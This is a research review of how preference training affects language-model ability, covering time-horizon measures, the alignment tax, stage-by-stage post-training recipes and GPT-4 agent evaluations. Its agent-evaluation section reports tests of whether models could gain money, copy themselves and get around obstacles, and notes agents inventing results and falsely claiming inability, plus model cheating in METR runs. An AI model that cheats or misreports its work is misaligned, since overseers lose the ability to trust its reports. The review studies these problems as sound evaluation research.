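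"Incoherent" therefore sounds worse than it is, and a model could become more useful and more incoherent at the same time. A high value means that the model fails tests it passes on other attempts, and pass@k ignores these failures when any of the k attempts passes. When incoherence is low, another attempt won't fix the failures.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on software problems, multiple-choice exams and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more variance dominated their errors. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared attempts at the same task, dividing them at the median length. The longer attempts still had clearly higher error-incoherence. The two halves had similar average scores, which suggests that the longer attempts weren't long because something went wrong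 early, since that would probably have made their scores noticeably worse.

Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Averaging answers from several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts. This works for exams, but an agent usually can't undo its actions to make several attempts and average them.

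In a smaller experiment that comes closer to the problem of finishing a long task, Hägele and colleagues trained models with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that their ability to identify the right target improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably over many steps. The models learned only by imitation, so the experiment did not test whether reinforcement learning would make them more reliable.

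The experiments on full-size models also don't compare error-incoherence before and after any stage of training. They do include the accuracy of Qwen3 as a base model, as an instruction-tuned model and with thinking enabled, and accuracy rises more steeply with size for the thinking models. But the researchers scored the other two without letting them write anything, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of having a chance to reason.

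Hägele and colleagues also report an earlier survey that used the decision-theoretic meaning. One group of people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence. A separate group ranked them by how well their behaviour could be explained as "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function". The second group tended to rank entities as less coherent if the first group had ranked them as more intelligent. These results reflect the impressions of eleven people and have no bearing on whether an agent can finish a long job.

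### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of performance on long tasks is the 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do without human help. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes rather than by the number of steps.

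METR pays professionals to do the tasks against the clock, or estimates the time where nobody has finished. The model then attempts each task several times. The current suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between a second and more than 20 hours. As METR (2026) explains in an analysis of its own method, it fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

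$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls with length. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model has a 67% chance on a one-hour task and a 33% chance on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is half an hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the model usually finishes much faster. METR's long tasks are meant to be indivisible, like debugging a system in which each fix reveals another fault. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. Indivisible tasks make the time horizon relevant to multi-step coherence, but tasks that take people longer are often harder as well, and a model may fail one because it lacks the expertise.

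GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every step carried the same small risk of failure, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results. The consistent failures look more like missing abilities than the model losing track of the task.

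The measure has also become less precise as models have improved. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6's was about 12 hours, or about 7 when METR left out the publicly available tasks. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record. This happened because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The values also depend on how METR scores runs in which a model cheats.

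Other kinds of work give very different results. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software (METR, 2026). The main suite also has no tasks in which the model must work with a person over several exchanges. A 50% success rate is too low for work that has to be right nearly every time, and measuring the horizon at 99% success would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

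METR's original paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, better reasoning and better tool use. Reliability and adaptation correspond to $p$ and $r$ in the formulas above. But METR tests models only after all their training is finished, so its results can't tie the growth to preference training or any other single stage.

A comparison of training stages would also have to keep the test conditions the same, because they affect scores a great deal. Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* gives the example of GPT-5.2, which gained 6 to 15 points on a benchmark of command-line tasks when it had three to five times as long to finish. On one puzzle environment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one built by hand for that environment. A base model in a scaffold designed for chat models could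 easily fail a long task because it never produced a command in the right format, and we couldn't tell from that failure whether it could keep to a goal.

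## Evidence from exams and single answers

The simplest way to see what preference training does is to give a model the same short tasks before and after it. Exam questions, reading tests and single user requests don't measure whether a model keeps to a goal over many steps, but they are easy enough to run on every version. Raters clearly prefer models after RLHF, but scores on standard tests have risen in some cases, fallen in others and sometimes hardly changed.

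### The small model that raters preferred

The best-known result comes from InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). At each size, they compared the base model with a version after SFT and a version after RLHF, called InstructGPT. Raters judged the models' answers to requests from OpenAI customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. They preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size.

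GPT-3 often lost to InstructGPT because it didn't answer the question. When a prompt showed a short program and asked what the list C was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options. InstructGPT explained the list, though not quite correctly. GPT-3 does answer that question about half the time, so much of InstructGPT's gain here was that it attempted the task more reliably.

The researchers tried to make the comparison fairer by adding examples to the start of GPT-3's prompts. Two of them spent an hour each looking for good examples, and they kept the set that scored best with the reward model. The largest InstructGPT beat plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons and GPT-3 with examples in 71%, so an hour or two of work on the prompt removed a good part of InstructGPT's advantage, but far from all of it.

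Both of those figures include the effect of SFT. InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which is a better estimate of how much the preference stage added, as judged by raters. They also rated InstructGPT better than GPT-3 at following explicit constraints. On tasks where the prompt contained all the necessary information, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of answers, against 41% for GPT-3. So the raters were rewarding both obedience and accuracy.

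### The alignment tax

Plain RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests. Researchers call this an alignment tax, which *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) defines as a gain in preference that comes with worse performance on other language tasks. In the opposite case, an alignment bonus, training a model to be a better assistant also raises its test scores.

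The table shows Ouyang and colleagues' published results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples. Every score is out of 100, but the tests use different scales.

| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF | RLHF plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Numerical questions about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
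| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

Rough estimates from these columns show that the preference stage's share of the change varies widely by task, even within one model. Of the 50 points gained on TruthfulQA, 48 (96%) came after SFT. The preference stage accounts for only 1 point in 10 of the change on RTE, but about 78% of the loss on SQuADv2.

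These shares are also approximate because the reinforcement learning started from a different version of the SFT model than the one in the table. The model in the table was trained on its example answers sixteen times. The other version was trained on them twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. Some of the difference between the SFT and RLHF columns may come from this difference in training.

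The large gain on TruthfulQA also needs careful interpretation. The test asks about common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. A base model may repeat a popular myth even when it has the information to answer correctly. The result also depended heavily on the prompt. The RLHF model had become much more likely to decline to answer, and when the instructions told models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain, 88% of its answers were true but only 38% were both true and informative. With the same instructions, 23% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative.

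Some apparent losses of skill are only changes in the model's habits. Without examples in the prompt, SFT lowered GPT-3's DROP score from 27.5 to 15.8, but with four example passages the SFT model did as well as GPT-3. The RLHF model remained more than seven points behind even with the examples, so it is more plausible that it lost some skill, or at least that ordinary prompting doesn't undo the loss.

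Ouyang and colleagues found a fairly good remedy. While the model practised on customers' requests, they kept training it to predict ordinary pretraining text as well. This adds a term to the quantity that RLHF maximises:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

Here $D_{\text{pretrain}}$ is the pretraining text, $\log \pi(x)$ is higher when the model better predicts $x$, a piece of that text, and $\gamma$ sets how much this prediction counts in training. Most of the losses shrank or disappeared (last column of the table), and raters liked the model about as much as before. The name InstructGPT usually refers to the models trained this way.

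The simpler fix of strengthening the penalty on drift didn't work. On the smallest model, the researchers raised the penalty to a hundred times its default value and still couldn't recover the losses on DROP and SQuADv2, while the reward fell considerably. The stronger penalty probably failed because it measures drift only on answers to the requests used in training. A model can stay close to its starting point on those answers and still get worse at translation.

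Adding pretraining text during RLHF showed that the alignment tax was avoidable. The model also ended up ahead of GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but the extra text, rather than the preference training, could explain that gain.

The size of the tax also depends on what the reward measures. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards* designed a reward with parts that checked whether an answer was relevant and treated different kinds of request differently. Leaving out any one part made the tax clearly worse on a collection of unfamiliar language tasks. The problem can also arise without preference data or reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), training a model on mathematics with SFT lowered its scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, whereas training with reinforcement learning left those scores essentially unchanged.

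### Why raters and tests disagree

Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest GPT-3, even though it did clearly worse on these tests. With examples in the prompt, InstructGPT scored 55.9 on HellaSwag against GPT-3's 79.1, and 23.9 on DROP against 35.3.

This is easy to reproduce with made-up numbers. Suppose a large base model attempts the task the user gave it on 40% of requests, and a small RLHF model does so on 90%. When both attempt the task, the large model gives the better answer 80% of the time. Raters always prefer an answer that attempts the task to one that doesn't, and choose at random if neither does. Only the small model attempts the task in 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of comparisons, and it wins all of these. Both models attempt it in 36%, of which the small model wins a fifth, and neither does in 6%, of which it wins half. Overall, the small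 model wins 64% of comparisons. It would win 20% if worked examples got both models to attempt every task.

A bare request from a customer resembles the first situation, and an exam with examples in the prompt resembles the second. Preference ratings on bare requests therefore give a lot of credit for attempting the task, while exams with examples give very little. The ratings are the right way to judge which model is more useful to someone who just types a request.

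The content differs too. According to Ouyang and colleagues, writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests, while classification and question answering, which are common in public tests, made up about 18%. SQuADv2 and the translation test are also scored by overlap with a reference answer, so a model that learns to reply in full, friendly sentences can lose marks even when it is right. Style could explain some of the 18-point fall, but I doubt it explains all of it, especially since the prompt contained examples of the expected format.

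Raters can also reward habits that an examiner wouldn't. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging arose because their instructions encouraged raters to reward humility.

### Larger models and the alignment bonus

OpenAI's 2022 results suggest a trade-off between being liked and doing well on tests. At about the same time, Anthropic's researchers mostly found no such trade-off in their larger models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had already reported that modest interventions to make models more helpful, honest and harmless didn't compromise the performance of large ones. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning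 from Human Feedback* extended this finding to full RLHF, in models with up to 52 billion parameters.

This study is unusually informative about preference training because it had no SFT stage with human-written answers. The researchers first used context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a fixed prompt were always present and is much closer to prompting than to teaching. All later fine-tuning was reinforcement learning from preferences. The researchers then averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, reading and common sense, including HellaSwag and TriviaQA.

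Small models got worse after RLHF, in some cases severely. The two largest, with roughly 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, did better than their base models when the prompt contained no examples, and about equally well when it included some. TriviaQA was the only test on which they didn't improve.

We would expect that pattern if preference training mainly saved users the trouble of writing examples. The training raised usable ability, but on average the trained models did no better than the base models could with a good prompt. "Alignment bonus" is a fair name for this gain, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the models acquired new knowledge.

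The researchers also applied RLHF to models already trained on code. The preference data came from conversations in ordinary language, yet the models afterwards wrote better Python on HumanEval, a programming test. The researchers presumed that this was because the models had become better at following instructions in general.

The Anthropic team expected that size helped, because larger models are less prone to forgetting old skills when they learn new ones. But size can't fully explain why the two laboratories' results disagree. GPT-3 was more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest model, and plain RLHF still lowered its HellaSwag score by about three or four points, with or without examples in the prompt. On SQuADv2 with examples, OpenAI's largest model lost 18 points, compared with 11 for its smallest. The laboratories also used different preference data, starting models and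 training procedures, and any of these could explain the disagreement. At the least, experiments on small models can be misleading about large ones, and large models can also lose points after RLHF.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's performance on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and OpenAI concluded that RLHF doesn't significantly affect the base model's capability.

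OpenAI's exam method explains much of this. For multiple-choice questions, each prompt included examples from a similar exam, with explanations and answers, and the model wrote its own explanation before choosing a letter. This format helps a base model considerably and removes most of the advantage that post-training would give. The result agrees with Anthropic's finding for prompts with examples, but it doesn't show how the two versions of GPT-4 would have compared on questions without this help. For the written questions, OpenAI used simple instructions instead, which should favor the RLHF model.

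Scores on individual exams can also rise and fall while the average stays the same, but those changes are hard to interpret. If a section has 45 questions and the model would get about 65% right in the long run, chance alone produces a standard error of seven points, so a drop of nine points could easily be luck. The average over many exams is much more reliable, but it supports only the claim that in 2023, post-training did not much change GPT-4's performance on multiple-choice exams once the prompt had shown it what to do. These exams have little in common with the work of an agent, on which GPT-4 needs separate tests.

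### When only the preference stage changes

The GPT-3 and GPT-4 comparisons are between a base model and a finished assistant. Some newer work describes what happened when developers added preference training to a model that could already answer questions.

NVIDIA's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) contains the most favourable result for the view that training on preferences improves ability. Its 49-billion-parameter model, LN-Super, had learned to reason by imitating solutions from DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA then ran two 500-step rounds of RLHF on general requests. LN-Super rose from 69.1 to 88.1 on Arena Hard, a benchmark that approximates people's preferences in conversation. It also improved on all of NVIDIA's other benchmarks except IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions.

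Those other benchmarks covered mathematics, science, coding and the use of software tools. Neither the requests nor the reward model was specialised for any of them. The researchers speculate that RLHF helps the model "better utilize its existing knowledge and skills". This guess is reasonable, and the short training makes it more believable.

The exception, a loss on IFEval, is the last result one would expect if preference training only made models more obedient. NVIDIA found that training for IFEval tended to hurt conversation, and vice versa. A rater (or a reward model imitating one) may well prefer an excellent 420-word answer to a mediocre one that respects a 400-word limit. So in this case preference training made the model less obedient in one measurable sense while apparently making it more useful in several others.

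When reasoning at length before answering, LN-Super improved between its SFT version and its final version from 50.0% to 60.0% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and from 63.8% to 66.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These gains can't all be credited to RLHF, because NVIDIA had also merged several versions of the model and run a short stage of reinforcement learning on instructions that a program could check, which by its account improved reasoning scores too. NVIDIA chose versions partly by their scores on reasoning benchmarks, which makes improvement on such benchmarks look a little larger than it is. The AIME result is also imprecise because the test has only 30 problems.

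LN-Super was also built from a Llama model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. The experiment therefore measures what another round of preference training adds, which could be more or less than the first round adds.

NVIDIA's smallest model, the 8-billion-parameter LN-Nano, gives a cleaner but less encouraging comparison. Its only training after SFT was two rounds of preference optimisation, which aimed to improve instruction following and control over when the model reasons. With reasoning on, its IFEval score rose from 69.9% to 79.3%. Its scores on GPQA-Diamond, the tool-use test and a set of 500 maths problems each rose by a point or less. Its scores on the two AIME tests fell by 1.2 and 4.5 points, though the larger fall was on a test of only 15 problems. Overall, the model seems to have become more obedient while its ability stayed about the same. This isn't a fair test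 of the LN-Super result, because the two models differed in size, training method and training aim.

*HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) describes how the South Korean company NAVER trained a model with SFT, then with RLVR on problems with checkable answers in mathematics, code and similar subjects. When RLHF followed RLVR, the model lost a little of the reasoning ability it had just gained. NAVER's researchers note that the developers of Qwen3 saw a similar pattern. NAVER solved the problem by mixing RLVR and RLHF in every batch, which kept the gains from each.

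The preferences themselves may not have caused the loss. The reward model scored only the final response, so it rewarded or penalized reasoning only through its effect on that response. NAVER's RLHF also included a fairly strong penalty for drifting away from the SFT version of the model, which predated RLVR. If the same penalty applied when RLHF came after RLVR, it would have pulled the model back towards the way it reasoned before RLVR. A loss of this kind would come from the training procedure, and a different reference model might prevent it.

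This could also explain why NVIDIA and NAVER got different results. LN-Super had learned its reasoning by imitation, and the penalty in its RLHF was a ten-thousandth of NAVER's, though the two algorithms differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Whether a preference stage helps or hurts reasoning seems to depend on what the model learned just before it and on what the penalty preserves.

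### Open recipes, stage by stage

Tülu 3's developers published their whole recipe, which shows where the preference stage fits among the others. That stage was DPO on about a million pairs of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, describes the stage's main effect as a substantial boost on chat tests such as Arena and AlpacaEval 2, along with some improvement in the skills taught during SFT. The next stage, RLVR, used only about 10,000 prompts, but *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that it improved the best DPO version of the 8-billion-parameter model on two mathematics tests and on IFEval.

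A million preference pairs had therefore left room for improvement in mathematics and precise instruction following, and training with a program that checked answers achieved some of that improvement with a hundredth as many prompts. The developers picked the final version by its scores on one of those mathematics tests and on IFEval, which probably exaggerates the gains from the last stage somewhat. RLVR also began with a model that DPO had already improved, so this sequence alone doesn't show how RLVR would have done without DPO.

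*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), on the Allen Institute's next generation of models, makes a stronger claim for preference data. The team trained a reasoning model through SFT, DPO and RLVR and observed gains at each stage. They argue that DPO, the preference stage, extended the model's reasoning beyond what SFT alone could provide and prepared it for reinforcement learning.

However, Olmo 3's developers curated its pairs for contrast in quality, rather than simply recording what raters liked, and they aimed to teach mathematics, coding and reasoning as well as conversation. DPO works on any pair in which one answer is better, no matter who or what judged it. A gain from this stage is therefore evidence that learning from comparisons can improve reasoning, but much weaker evidence that learning from human approval can.

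A stage's share of the total gain is also less meaningful than it looks, because whichever stage first gets a model to answer in the expected format is credited with every mark previously lost to the wrong format. That stage is usually SFT, because it comes first. If a recipe began with preference training, as Anthropic's did in 2022, the preference stage would be credited instead. The fairest way to measure a stage's contribution is to leave it out, retrain the later stages and compare the finished models. Ettinger and colleagues have released the data, code and models from every stage, so other researchers can run that experiment.

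### How much a prompt recovers

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports how much examples in a prompt achieve on their own in four small base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The study mainly tests whether AI agents can carry out post-training. For comparison, it also includes scores for the base models before post-training and for the official versions that the developers had tuned to follow instructions.

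| Benchmark | Base model, chat format | Base model, examples | Official tuned model | Share of gap closed by examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 85.0 | 0% |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 70.2 | 9% |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 29.2 | 12% |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 43.3 | 28% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 71.5 | 32% |
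| School maths (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 87.0 | 37% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 36.2 | 51% |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 51.1 | 24% |

On average, prompting more than doubled the base models' scores but closed only about a quarter of the gap. The 51.1% figure reflects all of post-training, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining three quarters came from RLHF.

The first column understates what the base models could do. Rank and colleagues presented the questions in a chat format, with markers for whose turn it is, which suits a tuned model far better than a base model. The second column shows scores without that format. On GPQA, the base models scored 8.5% where random guessing would give 25%, so they were mostly failing to give a usable answer. With examples, they scored 22.6%, which closed half of the gap on this test but was still below guessing, so they had not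 yet shown any knowledge of science.

In 2023, GPT-4's base model, when given examples, did as well on exams as the post-trained model. The base versions of these small models did far worse than the post-trained ones. Size may partly explain the difference. The tests may too, since none of GPT-4's multiple-choice questions required a model to call a software tool with exact arguments. Post-training has also changed. Developers now spend much of it teaching models to reason at length, which takes more than a few examples to imitate. It is therefore hard to judge what post-training as a whole adds today from the GPT-4 result, or what preferences add from the PostTrainBench figures.

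A low score with examples also doesn't prove that a base model lacks an ability. Base models given examples averaged 1.7% on tool use. When Claude Opus 4.6 had ten hours and a single graphics processor to train each of them for that task, the average rose to 75.9%. Another agent, using GPT-5.1 Codex Max, raised Gemma-3-4B's score to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own tuned version. Ten hours is more than "light" training suggests, so the models probably learned some of the ability during that time. But it is still tiny compared with pretraining, so it is likely that the models already had most of what the task needed and that the examples failed to bring it out.

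## Evidence from GPT-4 as an agent, before and after post-training

GPT-4's base model matched the RLHF version on multiple-choice exams with worked examples, but it did far worse as an agent. Two evaluations from 2023 and 2024 compare versions of GPT-4 on tasks that need tools and several steps. The models are long obsolete, but the results show how much an agent's performance can depend on post-training and how hard it is to tell which part of post-training is responsible.

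### An early version against the release version

The older evaluation came from the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR. The team wanted to know whether language models could acquire money and computing power, copy themselves to new machines and get around obstacles without human help. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents and gave each agent one try at each of 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a file system. Others included listing the BBC's ten most-read articles, making a phone call through a programming interface, and setting up an open language model on a rented server.

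Two of the agents used nearly the same scaffold, which let the model run commands, browse the web and hand subtasks to new copies of itself. One ran on GPT-4-early, a pre-release version, and the other on the version released in March 2023, which OpenAI had tuned further for helpfulness and harmlessness. In July 2023, Kinniment and colleagues wrote that the release model completed three more tasks than the early one. In their January 2024 revision, they changed this to "a few additional tasks" without explaining why.

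The revision also has a table of outcomes that doesn't name the four agents, but three are recognisable from runs described elsewhere in the report. The fourth, which must be the one with the early model, completed only the password search. The agent with the release model completed that task, the phone call, the BBC list and a question about an Austrian election that can be answered from Wikipedia. So it still seems to have completed three more tasks than the agent with the early model.

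The release agent completed three tasks that the early agent failed, and the early agent completed none that the release agent failed. This is weak evidence that the release agent is better, because if the two were equally good, there would be a one in eight chance of all three differences favouring it. The scaffold mattered almost as much as the model. In a simpler scaffold with no web browser, the release model completed two tasks instead of four.

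The early model could also take in only about 6,000 words at once, while the release model could take in roughly 24,000 (32,000 tokens). When an agent ran out of room, the scaffold dropped its oldest actions, so the early agent would have lost the record of its work sooner, whatever its training. Two of the three extra tasks involved reading web pages, which fill that room quickly. The team had also developed its browsing tool partly on the BBC task, which makes that task a poor test of either agent.

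Human overseers watched the runs, mainly to keep the agents from affecting the outside world. They also overrode refusals by replacing them with a general statement that the model would go ahead, and the model continued from there. In one long run by the release model, this happened ten times, on about 6% of its actions. Without the overseer, that run might well have ended at the first refusal. Extra training for harmlessness presumably made the release model refuse more often, but the overrides kept this drawback out of the results. The comparison is therefore closer to measuring how often a model succeeds once it attempts a task than how often it succeeds on its own.

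A bigger problem is that the early model was not a base model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes it as "fine-tuned for instruction following". In one respect this makes the comparison more relevant to preference training, because both versions could follow instructions and the later one would not score higher just for answering. But the early model may have had some RLHF too, since OpenAI never published how it tuned either version. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* mentions RLHF but gives no further details of the training method.

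Kinniment and colleagues called the result a possible example of fine-tuning that improves abilities relevant to autonomy. Christiano, a co-author, had doubted six months earlier that RLHF increased risky capabilities.

All four agents could often write a plausible plan and carry out many of its steps, but they coped badly when something went wrong. On more than half of the tasks it didn't complete, one agent ended up stuck in a loop, repeating actions that had already failed. Agents also invented results and claimed that they couldn't do things that they could. They recovered best when an error message was informative. The team ran the models at temperature 0, so they always picked the most probable token. This makes runs easier to reproduce, but it probably made the loops worse, since similar text in the context tends to produce the same action.

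### METR's comparison with the base model

In March 2024, METR published a comparison that included GPT-4's base model. METR ran the base model, the March 2023 release and the June 2023 update in the same simple scaffold, which read commands from the model's text, ran them in Bash or Python, and added the output to the prompt. The base model's prompt also contained a short demonstration of an agent at work. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably had a different base model, which would mean that any difference couldn't be attributed to post-training alone.

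The test had 195 tasks in 12 families, some written by the team and others taken from public benchmarks. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, which was meant to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. The base model succeeded on 5±2% of the tasks and the June 2023 version on 30±6% (95% confidence intervals). METR compares this gain to the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most elaborate agent.

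The researchers then tried to improve the June version themselves with better prompts, more tools and a reward model for choosing actions. Its success rate rose to 38±6%, which wasn't a significant gain. They tentatively concluded that it is hard to make an agent dramatically better once the model's developer has competently fine-tuned it.

If a task has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed, a 5% overall success rate means about 74% per step, and 30% means about 89%. The error rate per step falls from 26% to 11%. Unreadable commands alone could explain that difference. If the base model were exactly as good as the June version, except for a 16% chance at each step of writing a command that the scaffold couldn't read, which ended the run, its success rate would be about 5% instead of 30%.

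This may be why the base model did so much better on exams, where each question needs only one answer in the format shown. An agent has to get the format right at every step, in a context that fills up with its own output.

### Whether the gain belongs to RLHF

METR's result is weak evidence that RLHF makes models better at long tasks, because it is doubtful that the gain came from RLHF, that the base model had a fair chance, or that the tasks were both long and a fair sample.

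The 25-point gain comes from everything OpenAI did to the model between pretraining and June 2023, including RLHF and almost certainly SFT. The June version could call tools through a dedicated format, so OpenAI had presumably trained it on examples of tool use too. METR had no version trained with SFT alone, so RLHF could account for most of the gain or hardly any.

The researchers spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt, and they say better results were probably possible. Work on newer models suggests how much a prompt can matter. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a base model from the Qwen3.5 family 100 real software problems. The model solved 4% when they wrote the interaction in JSON, a strict data format, and 33% when they used Markdown for the model's thoughts and XML tags for its commands. That difference of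 29 points, with no change to the model, is larger than the gap between GPT-4's base model and its June version. GPT-4's base model might have gained much less from a better prompt, but two days was too short to find out.

The base model's score also looks like the result of failing to answer questions. Questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, counted for 20% of the total. If they kept their usual four options, random guessing on them would have earned 5 points, the base model's entire score.

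The choice of tasks also favoured post-trained models. For some task families, METR first tried an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the family only if that agent had some success. Dropping impossible tasks widens the gap in percentage points. If the test had included another 195 tasks that no model could do, the scores would have been 2.5% and 15%, still a ratio of six to one. The filter could also have removed families that only a base model could do, while keeping those that only a post-trained model could do.

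Most of the tasks were probably not very long, either. In METR's table, question answering and reasoning carry 61% of the weight: 20% for GPQA, 20% for research questions from GAIA, 15% for rough numerical estimates, and 6% for finding the input that maximises an unknown function. Some of these, especially the GAIA questions, need several dependent steps, but many need little more than one piece of reasoning. The remaining 39% is closer to an agent's ordinary work, such as repairing a server or building a small web service. The overall scores don't show which tasks the gain came from. They would be the same if success on the questions had risen from 8% to 49% and both models had failed everything else.

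That extreme case is unlikely, and a sixfold increase is hard to explain away entirely. The study is good evidence that post-training made GPT-4 far more usable as an agent when given a prompt that a developer could write in a couple of days, but it is very weak evidence about RLHF in particular.

### Later comparisons with base models

Three papers from 2026 repeat the comparison with newer models, and their results at first seem to conflict on whether a base model can act as an agent. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) reports that base models score near zero on complete software tasks, even over many attempts, because they fail to operate the tools. But Qin and colleagues tested one of the same base models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and it scored 34% on SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt.

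The disagreement is mostly about how much help to give the model. Qin and colleagues presented the task as a document for the model to continue. They began each run with three steps that an instruction-tuned model had taken on the same problem. These steps could reveal where the relevant files were, but not the solution. If the model submitted without changing any code, or kept repeating an action, it got one hint. This help let them compare two base models with their post-trained versions. The figures are percentages.

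| | Qwen3.5 base | Qwen3.5 post-trained | MiMo-V2.5 base | MiMo-V2.5 post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solved in one attempt | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
| Agent tested its work | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Valid new edit after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Explicit submission | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
| No change to the code at the end | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |

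The base models already tested their work in most runs, but after a failed test, the post-trained versions edited the code again about twice as often. This is unusually direct evidence on error repair, although a new edit may not fix anything. The base models also often failed to finish. MiMo's in particular tended to keep exploring the code without ever changing it.

In Qin and colleagues' study, the post-trained models solved 1.4 and 2 times as many problems as their base models, compared with six times as many in METR's study. The base models had borrowed steps and hints, while the post-trained models ran in the ordinary scaffold without them, so Qin and colleagues call the comparison descriptive and not an estimate of what post-training adds. The extra help probably narrowed the gap.

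Base models have also changed since GPT-4. Qin and colleagues tracked their own model through five stages of pretraining. In the second stage, they added questions with answers and examples of instruction following to the training data. By the end of that stage, 97% of the model's tool calls were valid, up from 80%, but it still solved only 10% of the problems. In the third stage, they added records resembling agents' work and lengthened the context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The model then solved 27% of the problems.

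The model had almost mastered the format and still failed nine problems in ten, which counts against the idea that a base model lacks only the right format. The later gain came from predicting text, before any post-training, though the longer context may explain part of it. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) takes a similar approach on purpose, and reports that after SFT on each of three datasets, a base model with extra pretraining on agent data did better than an ordinary one. Developers may still call such a model a base model, but comparing it with its post-trained version leaves out the agent training it received during pretraining.

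Imitation can also have a large effect after pretraining. Yu and colleagues gave three base models identical supervised fine-tuning on 16.8 billion tokens and tested them on SWE-bench Verified.

| Base model | After SFT | Public score of the developer's post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 28.5% | 38.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 53.1% | 60.5% |
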